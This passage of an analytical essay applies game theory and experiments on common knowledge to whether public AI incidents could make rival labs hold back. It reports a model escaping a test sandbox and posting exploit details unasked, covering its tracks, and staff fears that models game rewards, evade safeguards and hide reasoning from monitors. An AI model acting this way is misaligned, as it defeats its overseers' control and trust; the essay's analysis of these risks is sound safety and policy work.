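Two further assumptions of the 1981 argument are doubtful here. One is that outsiders can verify whatever the laboratory publishes, and often they can't. The other is that they know which way the laboratory wants to sway them. Grossman's and Milgrom's sellers always want their goods to look better, but an AI company may have reasons to make its model look dangerous.

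### Warnings that sound like sales talk

A model that can break into any computer is both alarming and impressive. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way to signal "most powerful", and whether the talk of danger was cover for a shortage of computing power. This suspicion goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI judged its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release and, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts it, "the industry rolled its eyes". According to the same article, Anthropic had real evidence this time, having found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. The companies that maintain the software can confirm a vulnerability themselves, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm a claim that an early version of a model covered its tracks.

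Others see the labs' warnings as a bid for favourable rules. When US senator Chris Murphy responded to the GTG-1002 report by calling for tougher regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they govern. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun thought companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to win rules that would disadvantage open models, which anyone can download. A month before the disclosure, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

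Some of this suspicion is reasonable even towards an honest company. In the payoff table above, each laboratory does better when its rival shows restraint, whatever it does itself and whether or not the danger is real. Each would therefore like the other to believe in the danger, so a rival's warning is weak evidence unless the rival can prove it or gives something up by issuing it. Anthropic gave up sales by holding back Mythos Preview, which should count in its favour, though a critic who thought the company lacked the computing power to serve the model would give it less credit.

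### Published but hardly noticed

The Mythos Preview card also described a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher running the evaluation. The model found a multi-step way onto the open internet and emailed the researcher. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic added that the model hadn't shown any ability to reach its own weights or the company's internal systems.

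Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists this escape among the warnings that should have prepared people for the July attack and says it was "buried deep in a 244-page system card". That is somewhat unfair, because the escape was on page 55, first in the list of incidents that opens the alignment assessment, and journalists found it. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* opened with the sandwich story, Futurism retold it, and volunteers can look it up in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1613*.

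The episode mostly failed to register as a sign of misalignment. Researchers had asked the model to escape, so it was easy to treat the escape as a demonstration of hacking skill, which launch-day coverage such as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) also emphasized. The more telling evidence came eleven pages later in the card, where Anthropic reported that the model had used the same technique during training, when no one had asked it to. A reader in a hurry will also remember only half of the card's overall verdict. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin and, in the same paragraph, probably its greatest alignment risk so far, because a more capable model does more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

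GTG-1002 had none of these handicaps. Anthropic gave it a dedicated announcement, and it made front pages. Thirteen days later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) reported that a House committee wanted to question Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Another Anthropic executive appeared in his place at the hearing on 17 December. The campaign shared the agenda with quantum and cloud computing, as the title of the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025) suggests. Digital Spirits describes a sleepy hearing, after which the incident was almost forgotten by the new year.

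IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that members at the hearing concentrated on the Anthropic report, and quotes Representative Andy Ogles as saying, "If we don't get this right, we’re screwed". This attention didn't lead to restraint. It is hard to see why it would have, because the campaign was a case of misuse, and Anthropic itself argued that the abilities the attackers had exploited also made its model crucial for defence.

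Digital Spirits suggests that the July incidents broke through partly because the laboratories stressed their importance. That may well have helped, but Anthropic had stressed the importance of GTG-1002 too, so an authoritative messenger isn't enough.

### Could a closed meeting do the job?

Internal evidence reaches the public badly, but in principle the public doesn't need it. Common knowledge matters only among those whose decisions depend on each other. If six companies or two governments make the decisions, their representatives could examine the evidence together in a closed meeting and leave with common knowledge of it, without waiting for anything to go wrong. The previous section's example of common knowledge was such a meeting, between two heads of safety and an outside tester.

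Whether it would work depends on the channel:

| Channel | Who learns of the finding | What they know about one another | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private memo | Some staff at one laboratory | Recipients know who else is on the list | Rivals know nothing |
| Bilateral sharing | Two laboratories | The recipient knows that the sender knows, but the sender can't be sure that the message reached the people who decide | All other rivals |
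| Joint briefing | Everyone in the room | Everyone knows what the others heard | Those who weren't there, and whether the others believed it |
| Confidential report to a regulator | The laboratory and the regulator | The regulator knows about each laboratory, but the laboratories learn nothing about each other | Any message from the regulator back to all of them |
| Published system card | Anyone who reads it | Everyone knows that the others could have read it | Whether they did, and what they made of it |

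A published card reaches the most people, but a joint briefing helps coordination far more per person reached. The briefing resembles the mediator in the electronic mail game, who sends both players a single warning that could support restraint even if it failed up to a third of the time.

Regulators are well placed for that role. In a form for the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), Anthropic disclosed voluntary agreements under which US and British government institutes test its models before deployment. An institute that tests several companies' models could find the same danger in two companies' models when neither company knew that the other's model had it. But the institute helps the companies coordinate only if it tells both of them and lets each know that the other has been told. A government that also wants to win the race may prefer to say nothing, as governments have done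 after nuclear accidents.

Government action taken in private can even add to the uncertainty. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that officials had asked OpenAI in 2026 to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model over security concerns, and that companies were increasingly confused about the government's wish to review models before release. If a company doesn't know what officials have asked of its rivals, it can't tell whether a rival's delay is due to restraint, a government request or a technical problem.

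After the Mythos Preview announcement, members of the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed joint briefing with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CyberScoop. Someone who attended a separate closed briefing on the model told CyberScoop that members of both parties had focused on keeping the US lead in AI, "which basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power". This is one anonymous recollection, and the audience was legislators rather than developers. But if the account is accurate, people who heard the same evidence together took it as a reason to go faster.

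The objection is weaker on who has to attend. A chief executive who leaves a closed meeting convinced still has to explain the lost ground to a board, investors and perhaps a president, none of whom saw the evidence. The rival's chief executive knows this and has to allow for the chance that they will overrule the decision. Each person outside the room who could reverse a promise makes it less credible to those inside. Secrecy also means that hardly anyone will notice if a company breaks its word.

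Better institutions could fix some of this. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* proposes a registry in which laboratories, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would trigger action and what they would then do. A public authority would time-stamp and standardize the plans. The list of scenarios could be public while the plans stayed confidential among the parties, and a company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Rivals would then have common knowledge of each other's intentions, which they can't get from test reports. But the registry is still a proposal, and companies would have to agree to it beforehand, whereas boards, investors and ministers learn of a public event without anyone having to decide whom to include.

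### Half made public

Evidence can also leak, which puts it somewhere between a private memo and a publication. On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were increasingly worried about their companies' unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, they worried mainly that rewarding models for passing tests during training can teach them to game the rewards and get round safeguards, and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning, sometimes behind explanations designed to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop altogether. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* adds that sources described tests in which the systems had become difficult or, at times,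 impossible to control.

In February, Axios' *AI+* (2026) had already covered experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies who were warning of the dangers or resigning, but the November report concerned models still inside the two companies. Leaders at each could read that the other's staff shared their own staff's fears, and could assume that their counterparts had read the report too. That was a step towards common knowledge, and it didn't require the companies to talk to each other directly.

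But although the alarm became common knowledge, most of the evidence for it stayed inside the companies. Outsiders learned that some models hide their reasoning, but they didn't get the test results, rates or logs they needed to judge how serious this was. Two dozen people from companies with thousands of employees may also be unrepresentative, since contented staff have less reason to talk to reporters. Representative Greg Casar saw the gap and said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly.

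OpenAI replied that it had adopted new requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. On 30 November, six days after the report, Anthropic announced a delay in training. The timing alone can't show that the report influenced that decision.

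The report gave a rival deciding whether to hold back one reason to do so and one reason not to. Staff who build the models think them dangerous, which raises the probability of danger. Some of the same staff, as NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* also recounts, fear that their leaders will put commercial growth ahead of safety, which lowers the probability that those leaders will show restraint. In the game above, a laboratory that is 85% sure of the danger must be 84% confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, and one that is 95% sure must be 72% confident. Suppose the report raised an executive's estimate of the danger from 85% to 95% but cut confidence in the rival from 80% to 70%. The executive would still choose to race.

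## How publicity and vividness create common knowledge

The leaked staff warnings were public, but they were anonymous and described no single failure that a reader could picture. Whether an event can do better depends on three properties that are easy to confuse. An event is public if others saw it and each party knows they did. It is vivid if it holds attention and is easy to retell. It has authority if a credible source says it matters.

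Digital Spirits lists several AI incidents that lacked publicity, vividness or both. On 1 July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported on JadePuffer, apparently the first ransomware attacker to run on AI from start to finish. The story was vivid, but only a handful of specialist outlets covered it. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. Anthropic had issued a dedicated alert about the GTG-1002 espionage campaign but did not issue one for this attack, and the details came from lesser-known security firms. Most of those who could have responded to the two attacks never heard of them. More attention might have produced better defences rather than restraint, however, since people seem to have been behind both.

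### Publicity

The political scientist Michael Chwe made the fullest case for publicity in *Rational Ritual* (2001), which begins with two colleagues on a crowded bus, one near the front door and one near the back. A friend on the pavement shouts to them both to get off and join her for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does. If both hear the shout but the man at the back can't see whether his colleague heard it, he stays on. If they had caught each other's eye as the friend shouted, they could have got off together.

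Chwe argues that ceremonies, rallies and broadcasts work partly by creating common knowledge, as eye contact does between two people. Each member of the audience learns the message and also learns that the others have heard it. This would explain why censors usually crack down hardest on public communication, even when most people already know what the censors want to suppress.

Chwe also looked for evidence in the price of television advertising. He uses the term "social goods" for products that people want more if others have them too, either because the products have to work together, like computers, or because people consume them in company, like beer. Advertisers of social goods, unlike advertisers of bleach, should pay extra to reach viewers of a programme that those viewers know is popular, because each viewer will know that many others have seen the advertisement.

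Chwe compared 119 brands that advertised on three American networks during three months in 1988 and 1989. The 18 social brands paid an average of $10.20 to reach a thousand households, and the other 101 paid $5.40. The social brands also chose programmes with larger audiences, averaging 7.1 million households against 5.6 million. Most of the price difference came from who was watching, because advertisers pay more for some viewers, such as those with high incomes. After Chwe adjusted for these audience differences, social brands still paid $1.17 more per thousand households, a premium of about 20%. However, 13 of the 18 social brands were beers, and he acknowledged that the premium might reflect something about beer drinkers instead.

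A field experiment in Mexico separates the effect of publicity from that of content more clearly. *Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe, 2015) describes how Eric Arias tested an audio soap opera against domestic violence in a rural community in Oaxaca. The programme had a significant effect on listeners' attitudes to violence against women when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, but not when they heard it at home on a CD player.

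#### The loudspeaker experiments

A change in attitude may not lead to a change in decisions, and a villager gives up less by changing his mind than a laboratory would by holding back. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) studied choices with payoffs, using a version of the stag hunt. In this assurance game, two hunters can each take small prey alone or try for a stag together. Both earn more if they hunt the stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone earns less than one who settles for small prey.

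The experimenters varied how the participant and a prospective partner learned what cooperation would pay:

| Condition | How the partners learned the payoffs | What each knew about the other |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | Each found out separately | Nothing |
| Shared knowledge | A messenger told both | That the other had been told, up to a limited number of levels |
| Common knowledge | A loudspeaker told both at once | That both had heard, and so on without end |

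Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* describes four experiments with 1,033 participants in total. More participants attempted the risky joint option after a loudspeaker announcement than in either of the other two conditions. The payoffs were the same in all three, so the difference came from what participants believed about their partners.

This is consistent with the canteen experiment, where players treated a level or two of shared knowledge as if it were common knowledge and often lost money. Those players had no public announcement to compare it with. People will take a chance on shared knowledge when they have nothing better, and more of them will take a chance after hearing an announcement over a loudspeaker. Both experiments used ordinary participants and small or imaginary stakes, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its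 size among executives.

They also leave open why the loudspeaker works. People might respond to a public event directly, without inferring what others know, just as corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without having beliefs about each other. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) tested this in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* by asking people what the witnesses to an event could believe about one another.

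In a story from one study, Edward and his neighbour Sally are watering their shared garden when two cars crash in front of them. In another version, only Edward is outside, and Sally's roommate phones her to report the crash and say that Edward saw it. Participants rated how sure they were that Edward was thinking, for example, "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", or a longer thought that nested up to six such beliefs. When the characters saw the event together, participants were on average 88% sure that he was thinking of the event itself, and still 73% sure of the six-level thought.

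Finally, participants decided whether Edward would be justified in believing a sentence with eighteen levels that nobody can follow. After events that both characters witnessed openly, 63% thought he would, compared with 23% when only one character knew about the other. In a second study, which used animated videos, the figures were 89.5% for a public event and 17.5% for one that two people saw without seeing each other. The samples were small, at 60 and 57 people, but the gaps were large.

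People can therefore reach the higher levels of knowledge from a public event without working through each one, much as Lewis thought. This can spare rivals from having to exchange confirmations. But the 23% and 17.5% represent mistakes, in which participants saw common knowledge where there was none. An executive who has read a rival's private report could likewise wrongly assume that everyone in the industry understands the situation as she does.

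### Vividness

People can find an event striking without knowing whether anyone else has noticed it. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of neighbours who each peer through a gap in the curtains at a vandal in the courtyard. They all see him, but each has only private knowledge. Vividness therefore can't replace publicity, but it can make publicity more dependable, since a public document may still go unread.

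A vivid event also makes other people's attention easier to predict. Someone who couldn't stop thinking about an event can reasonably guess that others couldn't either, and that they will guess the same about her. The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of reasoning in 1960. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon. They had no reason to prefer it except that it stood out and they expected it to stand out to others.

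Retelling helps in a similar way. Chwe points out that someone who hears a message repeated learns that it is being repeated, so others have probably heard it too. A simple story is also likely to survive retelling intact. He contrasts the newspaper advertisements for two 1975 films. Those for *Jaws* showed a huge shark about to eat a swimmer, while those for *Nashville* showed 24 characters in a patchwork on the back of a denim jacket. Chwe suggests that a single image creates common knowledge better because each viewer can expect others to see it the same way. *Jaws* did far better at the box office, though two films are too few to show that the poster was the reason. A system card is more like the *Nashville* poster, since readers remember different parts of it and can't be sure which parts others remember.

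A vivid event can coordinate people even if it tells them nothing new. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson's presidential campaign aired a television advertisement in which a girl counts the petals of a daisy, a countdown takes over, and a nuclear bomb explodes. The advertisement never mentioned Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, who had supported the use of tactical nuclear weapons. In Chwe's interpretation, it brought out a fear many viewers already had and let each realise that others must be feeling it too. If the heads of several AI companies are already privately worried, a warning shot could have the same effect on them.

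#### Focusing events and signal value

Political scientists who study how sudden events affect policy call them focusing events. Thomas Birkland, whose *After Disaster* (1997) is the standard work, described these as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest greater harm to come, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. The last condition is close to common knowledge. An official who hears of an oil spill on the evening news knows that voters have heard of it too, and the industry has had no time to prepare its account.

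Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. All could move an issue up the agenda, but what followed depended heavily on who was ready to use the attention. Environmental groups had long wanted stricter rules on oil tankers. Congress had failed to agree on them for more than a decade, but passed them in 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. No comparable group campaigned for better hurricane preparation, and hurricanes led mostly to relief money. An AI incident might likewise lead mostly to spending if security software vendors are the only ones with a proposal ready.

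The amount of damage an event does is a poor guide to how much attention it gets. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic explained that a train crash can kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can have enormous social consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come, which Slovic called its signal value. His main example was the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time but imposed heavy costs on the nuclear industry.

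Signal value was highest for technologies that people both dreaded and felt they didn't understand. AI seems to be such a technology, which helps explain how an attack without casualties could alarm legislators. In the game between two laboratories, an event with high signal value makes each laboratory consider the danger more probable, so each needs less confidence in the other. But signal value depends on what people think an accident means, and they may be wrong. A harmless malfunction in a frightening technology can have more signal value than a serious failure in a familiar one.

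#### Does vividness persuade anyone?

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experimental evidence in 1982 and found little support for the common belief that vivid information is more persuasive than dull information. Most of the experiments presented the same information in both forms, for example with and without pictures or in colourful and plain language. The vivid form usually made little or no difference to people's conclusions.

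This counts against a simple version of premise 3, in which a dramatic event convinces executives of a danger after statistics have failed to. But Taylor and Thompson also noticed that experimenters usually made their subjects attend to both versions. When people could attend to one thing at the expense of another, whatever caught their attention carried more weight in their judgements. Executives and legislators have to choose what to attend to, because they have far more to read than they can. So vividness probably affects which danger they think about more than what they conclude about it.

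A vivid event could also change what a laboratory expects of its rival without convincing either of them of the danger. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described the third-person effect, the tendency of people to think that the mass media influence others more than themselves. A chief executive who isn't much moved by the coverage of an AI incident may still assume that it has alarmed her rival's board. She then becomes more confident that the rival will hold back, which may be the assurance she lacked. This is a fragile basis for restraint, though, because if each company expects the other to be alarmed and neither is, the first to slow down will do so alone.

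### Authority

Most people can't judge for themselves what an AI incident means. If a program breaks into a company's servers, they can understand what happened but can't tell whether it was an ordinary software fault or a sign of misalignment. A credible source can tell them, and when everyone hears the same source, each person also learns how the others have been told to interpret the incident.

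Laboratories are the obvious source of warnings, but their warnings can sound like sales talk. A company's warning about its own failure is more credible, because it hurts the company. When OpenAI described the July attack as a "warning shot", it was drawing attention to agents that it had failed to contain. Digital Spirits reports that on 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called Altman in for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve all its data on the incident. If OpenAI had only wanted to advertise its model's abilities, it had less damaging ways to do so. The attack may also have got more attention because it was more serious, since OpenAI's model had found and used a previously unknown security flaw.

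A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the three properties combine. In the game between two laboratories, one that puts the danger at 90% will hold back only if it is at least 78% confident that its rival will too. Suppose each laboratory will hold back if the event alarms it, and expects the other to follow the same rule. Suppose also that there is a 98% chance that the rival's leaders heard of the event, a 95% chance that they paid attention if they heard, and an 85% chance that they accepted its importance if they paid attention. The chance that the rival is alarmed is the product of these, 79%, which is just enough. If a less trusted source had announced the event, lowering the last figure to 80%, the result would be 74%, and both laboratories would race. An extremely public and vivid event can therefore still fail to produce restraint if its source has slightly too little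 authority.

### How heavily a public event weighs

Laboratories usually have both a public event and private evidence, and the private evidence may be much better. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin calculated how much weight each should get when people want to be right but also want to act like everyone else. They had financial markets in mind, but the model also fits laboratories deciding how cautious to be.

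Let θ be the right level of caution, which nobody knows. Everyone sees a public signal y, equal to θ plus some error. Each laboratory i also has a private signal xᵢ, with an error of its own. The public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a more precise signal is closer to the truth on average. Finally, r is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much each laboratory cares about matching the others. Its best choice is

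aᵢ = (1 − r) × (its estimate of θ) + r × (its estimate of the others' average choice).

If α = 1, β = 4 and r = 0.75, the private tests are four times as precise as the public event, and the laboratories care a great deal about matching one another's actions.

If a laboratory only wanted to be right, it would weight the signals by their precision, so the public event would get a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. But it also has to guess what the others think. It can't see their private tests, so its best guess is that they average out to its own estimate of θ. It knows exactly which public event they saw. So its estimate of the others' estimates gives the public event a weight of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.36. Its estimate of what the others think the others think gives it 0.49, and the next level gives it 0.59. The weight approaches 1 as the levels go up, so private evidence matters less and less.

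The laboratory's choice depends on all these levels together. Morris and Shin show that there is only one equilibrium, in which the weight on the public signal is

α / (α + β(1 − r)).

With the numbers above, the weight of the public event is 1/(1 + 4 × 0.25), or 0.5. The wish to stay in step has raised it from 0.2, although the event is no more accurate than before.

Suppose caution runs from 0 to 100. A laboratory's own tests point to 20, and a public AI failure points to 60. If the laboratory only wanted to be right, it would choose 28. Because it expects the others to respond to the failure, it chooses 40. The public failure then counts for as much as tests that are four times as precise. If r were 0.9, the failure would have a weight of 0.71, more than twice that of the tests. This supports the claim that a warning shot can change behaviour more than better internal evidence.

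#### When the public event misleads

Laboratories give a public event extra weight whether it suggests more caution or less. Suppose a laboratory's tests point to a caution level of 60, but the public has just watched an AI agent fail in a clumsy, rather comical way that suggests 20. If the laboratory weighted the two by precision, it would choose 52. If it also wants to match its rivals, it chooses 40, which is less cautious than its own evidence warrants.

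In the worked case, the average squared distance between a laboratory's choice and the right level of caution is 0.3125. Without the public event, it would be 0.25, with everyone relying on private tests. So the public event makes the laboratories less accurate overall, even though each responds to it rationally. With this r, a public event improves accuracy only if it is more than half as precise as the private tests. Morris and Shin add that people who give private information less weight have less reason to pay for it. A laboratory that expects to follow public events might therefore spend less on its own tests.

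The economist Lars Svensson replied that the model, properly read, favours openness. According to Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, he argued that public information does harm only when it is less precise than private information, which is rarely true of central banks. It may well be true of AI, because a laboratory can run thousands of tests on its own model, while the public sees one incident. But those tests don't cover rivals' models, and an incident at a rival may be the best evidence the laboratory has about them.

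Morris and Shin also assume that the group benefits only from accuracy, so the laboratories would gain nothing collectively by acting alike. This assumption is wrong for restraint, which is worth more when everyone joins in. In a variant by the economist Michael Woodford, where coordination is valuable in itself, better public information always helps.

A more serious limitation concerns premise 1. The public event gets extra weight only because each laboratory wants to be more cautious when the others are. Morris and Shin also analyze the opposite case, in which each wants to do less of what the others do. If a rival's caution makes racing more attractive, a laboratory will give the public event less weight than its precision warrants. With the same precisions and an equally strong wish to do the opposite, the event's share of the total weight falls from 0.2 to 0.125. Publicity can therefore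 help rivals in an assurance game, but in a race where each sees the other's caution as a chance to get ahead, it makes them rely more on their private evidence.

#### What people do in the laboratory

Cornand and Heinemann tested the model with 288 participants in Strasbourg, mostly students. The computer drew a number between 50 and 450, then gave each member of a pair a private hint and gave both members a common hint. The hints were equally reliable, each within 10 of the number. Participants earned more for choosing a number close to the one drawn, close to their partner's choice, or both, depending on the stage.

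When participants were paid only for accuracy, they gave the two hints equal weight, as they should. When matching their partner mattered too, they gave the common hint more weight, but less than the theory predicts (two-thirds when r = 0.5). Even when they were paid only for matching, and both partners could have earned the maximum by repeating the common hint, they kept using their private hints, so their answers did not match.

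Cornand and Heinemann found that participants behaved roughly as if they stopped after two steps of reasoning. Someone at the first step weights the signals by precision alone, and someone at the second step responds to people who do that. Laboratories that reasoned this way in the worked case would give the public event a weight of 0.32, which is below the full theory's 0.5 but above 0.2. The laboratory in the earlier example would move from 28 to about 33 instead of to 40. Misleading events would also be less dangerous. Cornand and Heinemann calculate that when people reason only this far, more precise public information always makes the group more accurate.

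Participants in these experiments also had the public signal on their screens, whereas in practice people have to choose what to look at. *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* adds that choice. In theory, people who want to match others should attend more to public announcements and therefore give them more weight. Participants did both, but less than predicted, partly because they gave the announcements too little attention and partly because they stopped reasoning early. A vivid event might correct the lack of attention, since people hardly have to choose to notice it, but it would not make them reason further.

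## How disagreement about an event's meaning cancels its effect

Publicity can make it common knowledge that an AI system has failed. Premise 4 also requires rivals to draw the same lesson from the failure and be confident that the others have drawn it. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test and deletes another company's files, and every newspaper covers the story. Each laboratory knows about the deleted files and knows that its rivals do too. But one laboratory may conclude that AI systems have begun to pursue aims of their own, while another concludes that somebody set up a network badly, so there is no common knowledge of what the event means.

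### One event, two readings

Laboratories A and B each start 30% sure that the danger is real, and both read about the deleted files. A thinks such an event is nine times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, A multiplies its odds of danger by nine, from 3:7 to 27:7, which raises its belief to 79%. B thinks the event is equally likely either way, because badly configured networks fail whatever an AI system's goals are, so its belief stays at 30%.

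By the threshold formula from the earlier game, (3 − d)/(3d), where d is the belief in danger, A must now be about 93% confident that B will hold back before A will hold back too. B's belief in danger is below the 75% cut-off, so B will race whatever it expects A to do.

A knows that B has seen the news, but not how B interpreted it. If A thinks there is an even chance that B read the event the other way, it can put the probability that B will show restraint at 50% at most, so A races. A would race even if it were 90% sure that B agreed.

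The same calculation for other events, again starting from 30%, gives these figures:

| How many times likelier the event is if the danger is real | Belief in danger afterwards | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Restraint impossible |
| 5 | 68% | Restraint impossible |
| 7 | 75% | 100% |
| 9 | 79% | 93% |
| 20 | 90% | 78% |
| 100 | 98% | 69% |

Joint restraint is therefore possible only if both laboratories judge the event at least seven times as likely to occur if the danger is real as if it isn't. Above that threshold, the more alarming A finds the event, the less confident it needs to be that B also took it seriously. But A needs at least two-thirds confidence even when it is certain of the danger. So if A thinks there is an even chance that B dismissed the event, A will not hold back, however alarmed it is.

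Laboratories can also agree that an event was serious but disagree about the remedy. If B decides on stronger containment, it can keep training its models while it builds that containment, and A gains no more assurance of B's restraint than if B had seen no danger. Commentators disagreed about the July attack in much this way.

### Can the laboratories talk it out?

Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which defined common knowledge, also contains a theorem that seems to rule this situation out. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior beliefs, and their current probabilities for something are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two people have quite different information.

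The proof uses the list of possibilities from Aumann's definition of common knowledge. The list divides into groups of possibilities that A can't tell apart. If it is common knowledge that A puts the danger at 79%, A's probability must be 79% in every group, so the probability of danger across the whole list is 79%. The list also divides into groups of possibilities that B can't tell apart. If it is common knowledge that B puts the danger at 30%, the same reasoning makes the probability across the whole list 30%. A and B share a prior, so the probability across the list must be the same for both, and the two estimates can't both be common knowledge.

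Aumann used a coin of unknown bias to illustrate how people come to agree. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, one exchange may not be enough, but they will eventually agree if they keep announcing their revised estimates. In a passage reproduced by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain that merely knowing someone's opinion gives a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

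A and B both started with a 30% belief in danger, but that isn't enough for them to do the same, because a prior in Aumann's sense also covers how likely each kind of event would be if the danger were real. If A and B differ on that only because B has seen logs that point to a badly configured network, B can tell A its estimate and their estimates will converge. But Aumann specified that the two must trust each other, and rival laboratories have good reasons not to.

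If the laboratories differ because they have always had different views of how AI systems behave, Aumann's theorem doesn't apply. The game theorist John Harsanyi had argued that rational people with exactly the same information have no basis for different probabilities. Aumann allowed that his theorem might count against this, since people who respect each other do "disagree heartily". They may each think the other is systematically biased. Aumann also relayed a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information they find unpleasant. Rival laboratories can easily explain each other's views in these terms. Laboratory A can attribute B's calm to B's investors, and B can attribute A's alarm to a wish for regulation.

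### Would more incidents settle it?

More evidence might resolve a disagreement that talking doesn't. A standard result holds that two people who watch the same long series of signals will end up agreeing, even if they start far apart. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, showed how much this depends on each person being sure how to read the signals. If both are certain that alarming incidents are more common when the danger is real, they will eventually agree, even if they differ on how much more common. If both allow some chance that the incidents are uninformative or point the wrong way, they may never agree. Shared evidence can even move people's estimates apart, as it did for A and B, who both began at 30% and ended 49 points apart.

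*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) argues that more of the same evidence can reasonably become less convincing. In its example, inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country have strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but if they find residue everywhere, they will start to suspect their instruments. Similarly, if every AI model in every test schemed against its developers, a sceptic could conclude that the tests provoke scheming.

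Some invented numbers illustrate the central case. A expects about 80% of AI incidents to look alarming if the danger is real, and 20% if it isn't. B expects about 70% if the danger is real and 30% if it isn't. Each allows five percentage points of leeway around its figures. Each also gives a 1% chance that incidents reveal nothing about the danger, in which case every proportion is equally likely. Over many years, 80% of the incidents look alarming. A predicted this, so it becomes more than 99% sure that the danger is real. The result falls outside both of B's ranges, so B decides that incidents reveal nothing and returns to its original 30% estimate that the danger is real.

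Both could have foreseen this. Each expected a proportion that the other would be unable to explain, so each was almost sure in advance that it would learn the truth and the other would not.

This result concerns very long series of incidents, however, and Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that beliefs can stay close together for a long time before they diverge. With the numbers above, after five incidents, four of them alarming, A would be at 96% and B at 84%. After fifty, forty of them alarming, both would be at about 99% or more. B's belief would fall back to near 30% only after several hundred incidents, when chance could no longer explain the gap between 80% and 70%. An AI race is likely to produce only a handful of major incidents before the important decisions, so B's return to 30% is unlikely to come in time to affect them. If B gives each incident some weight, a few may be enough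 to bring it close to A. The greater obstacle is a B that gives them no weight at all, as in the example of the deleted files.

Long-run disagreement also depends on how each side treats surprises. If B thought proportions far from 70% were extremely improbable even when its model was slightly wrong, as under a normal distribution, it would treat 80% as a fluke and still conclude that the danger was real. If B thought such proportions were less improbable, as under a distribution with fatter tails, the disagreement could persist however small B's initial doubt was.

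### What people learn from a lucky escape

Bayes' rule describes how careful reasoners would respond to an event, but experiments on near misses show that people often take an escape from harm as a sign of safety.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures because managers count near misses as successes. In one experiment, people read about a project manager who had cut corners before the launch of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed or succeeded only through luck. Readers rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed.

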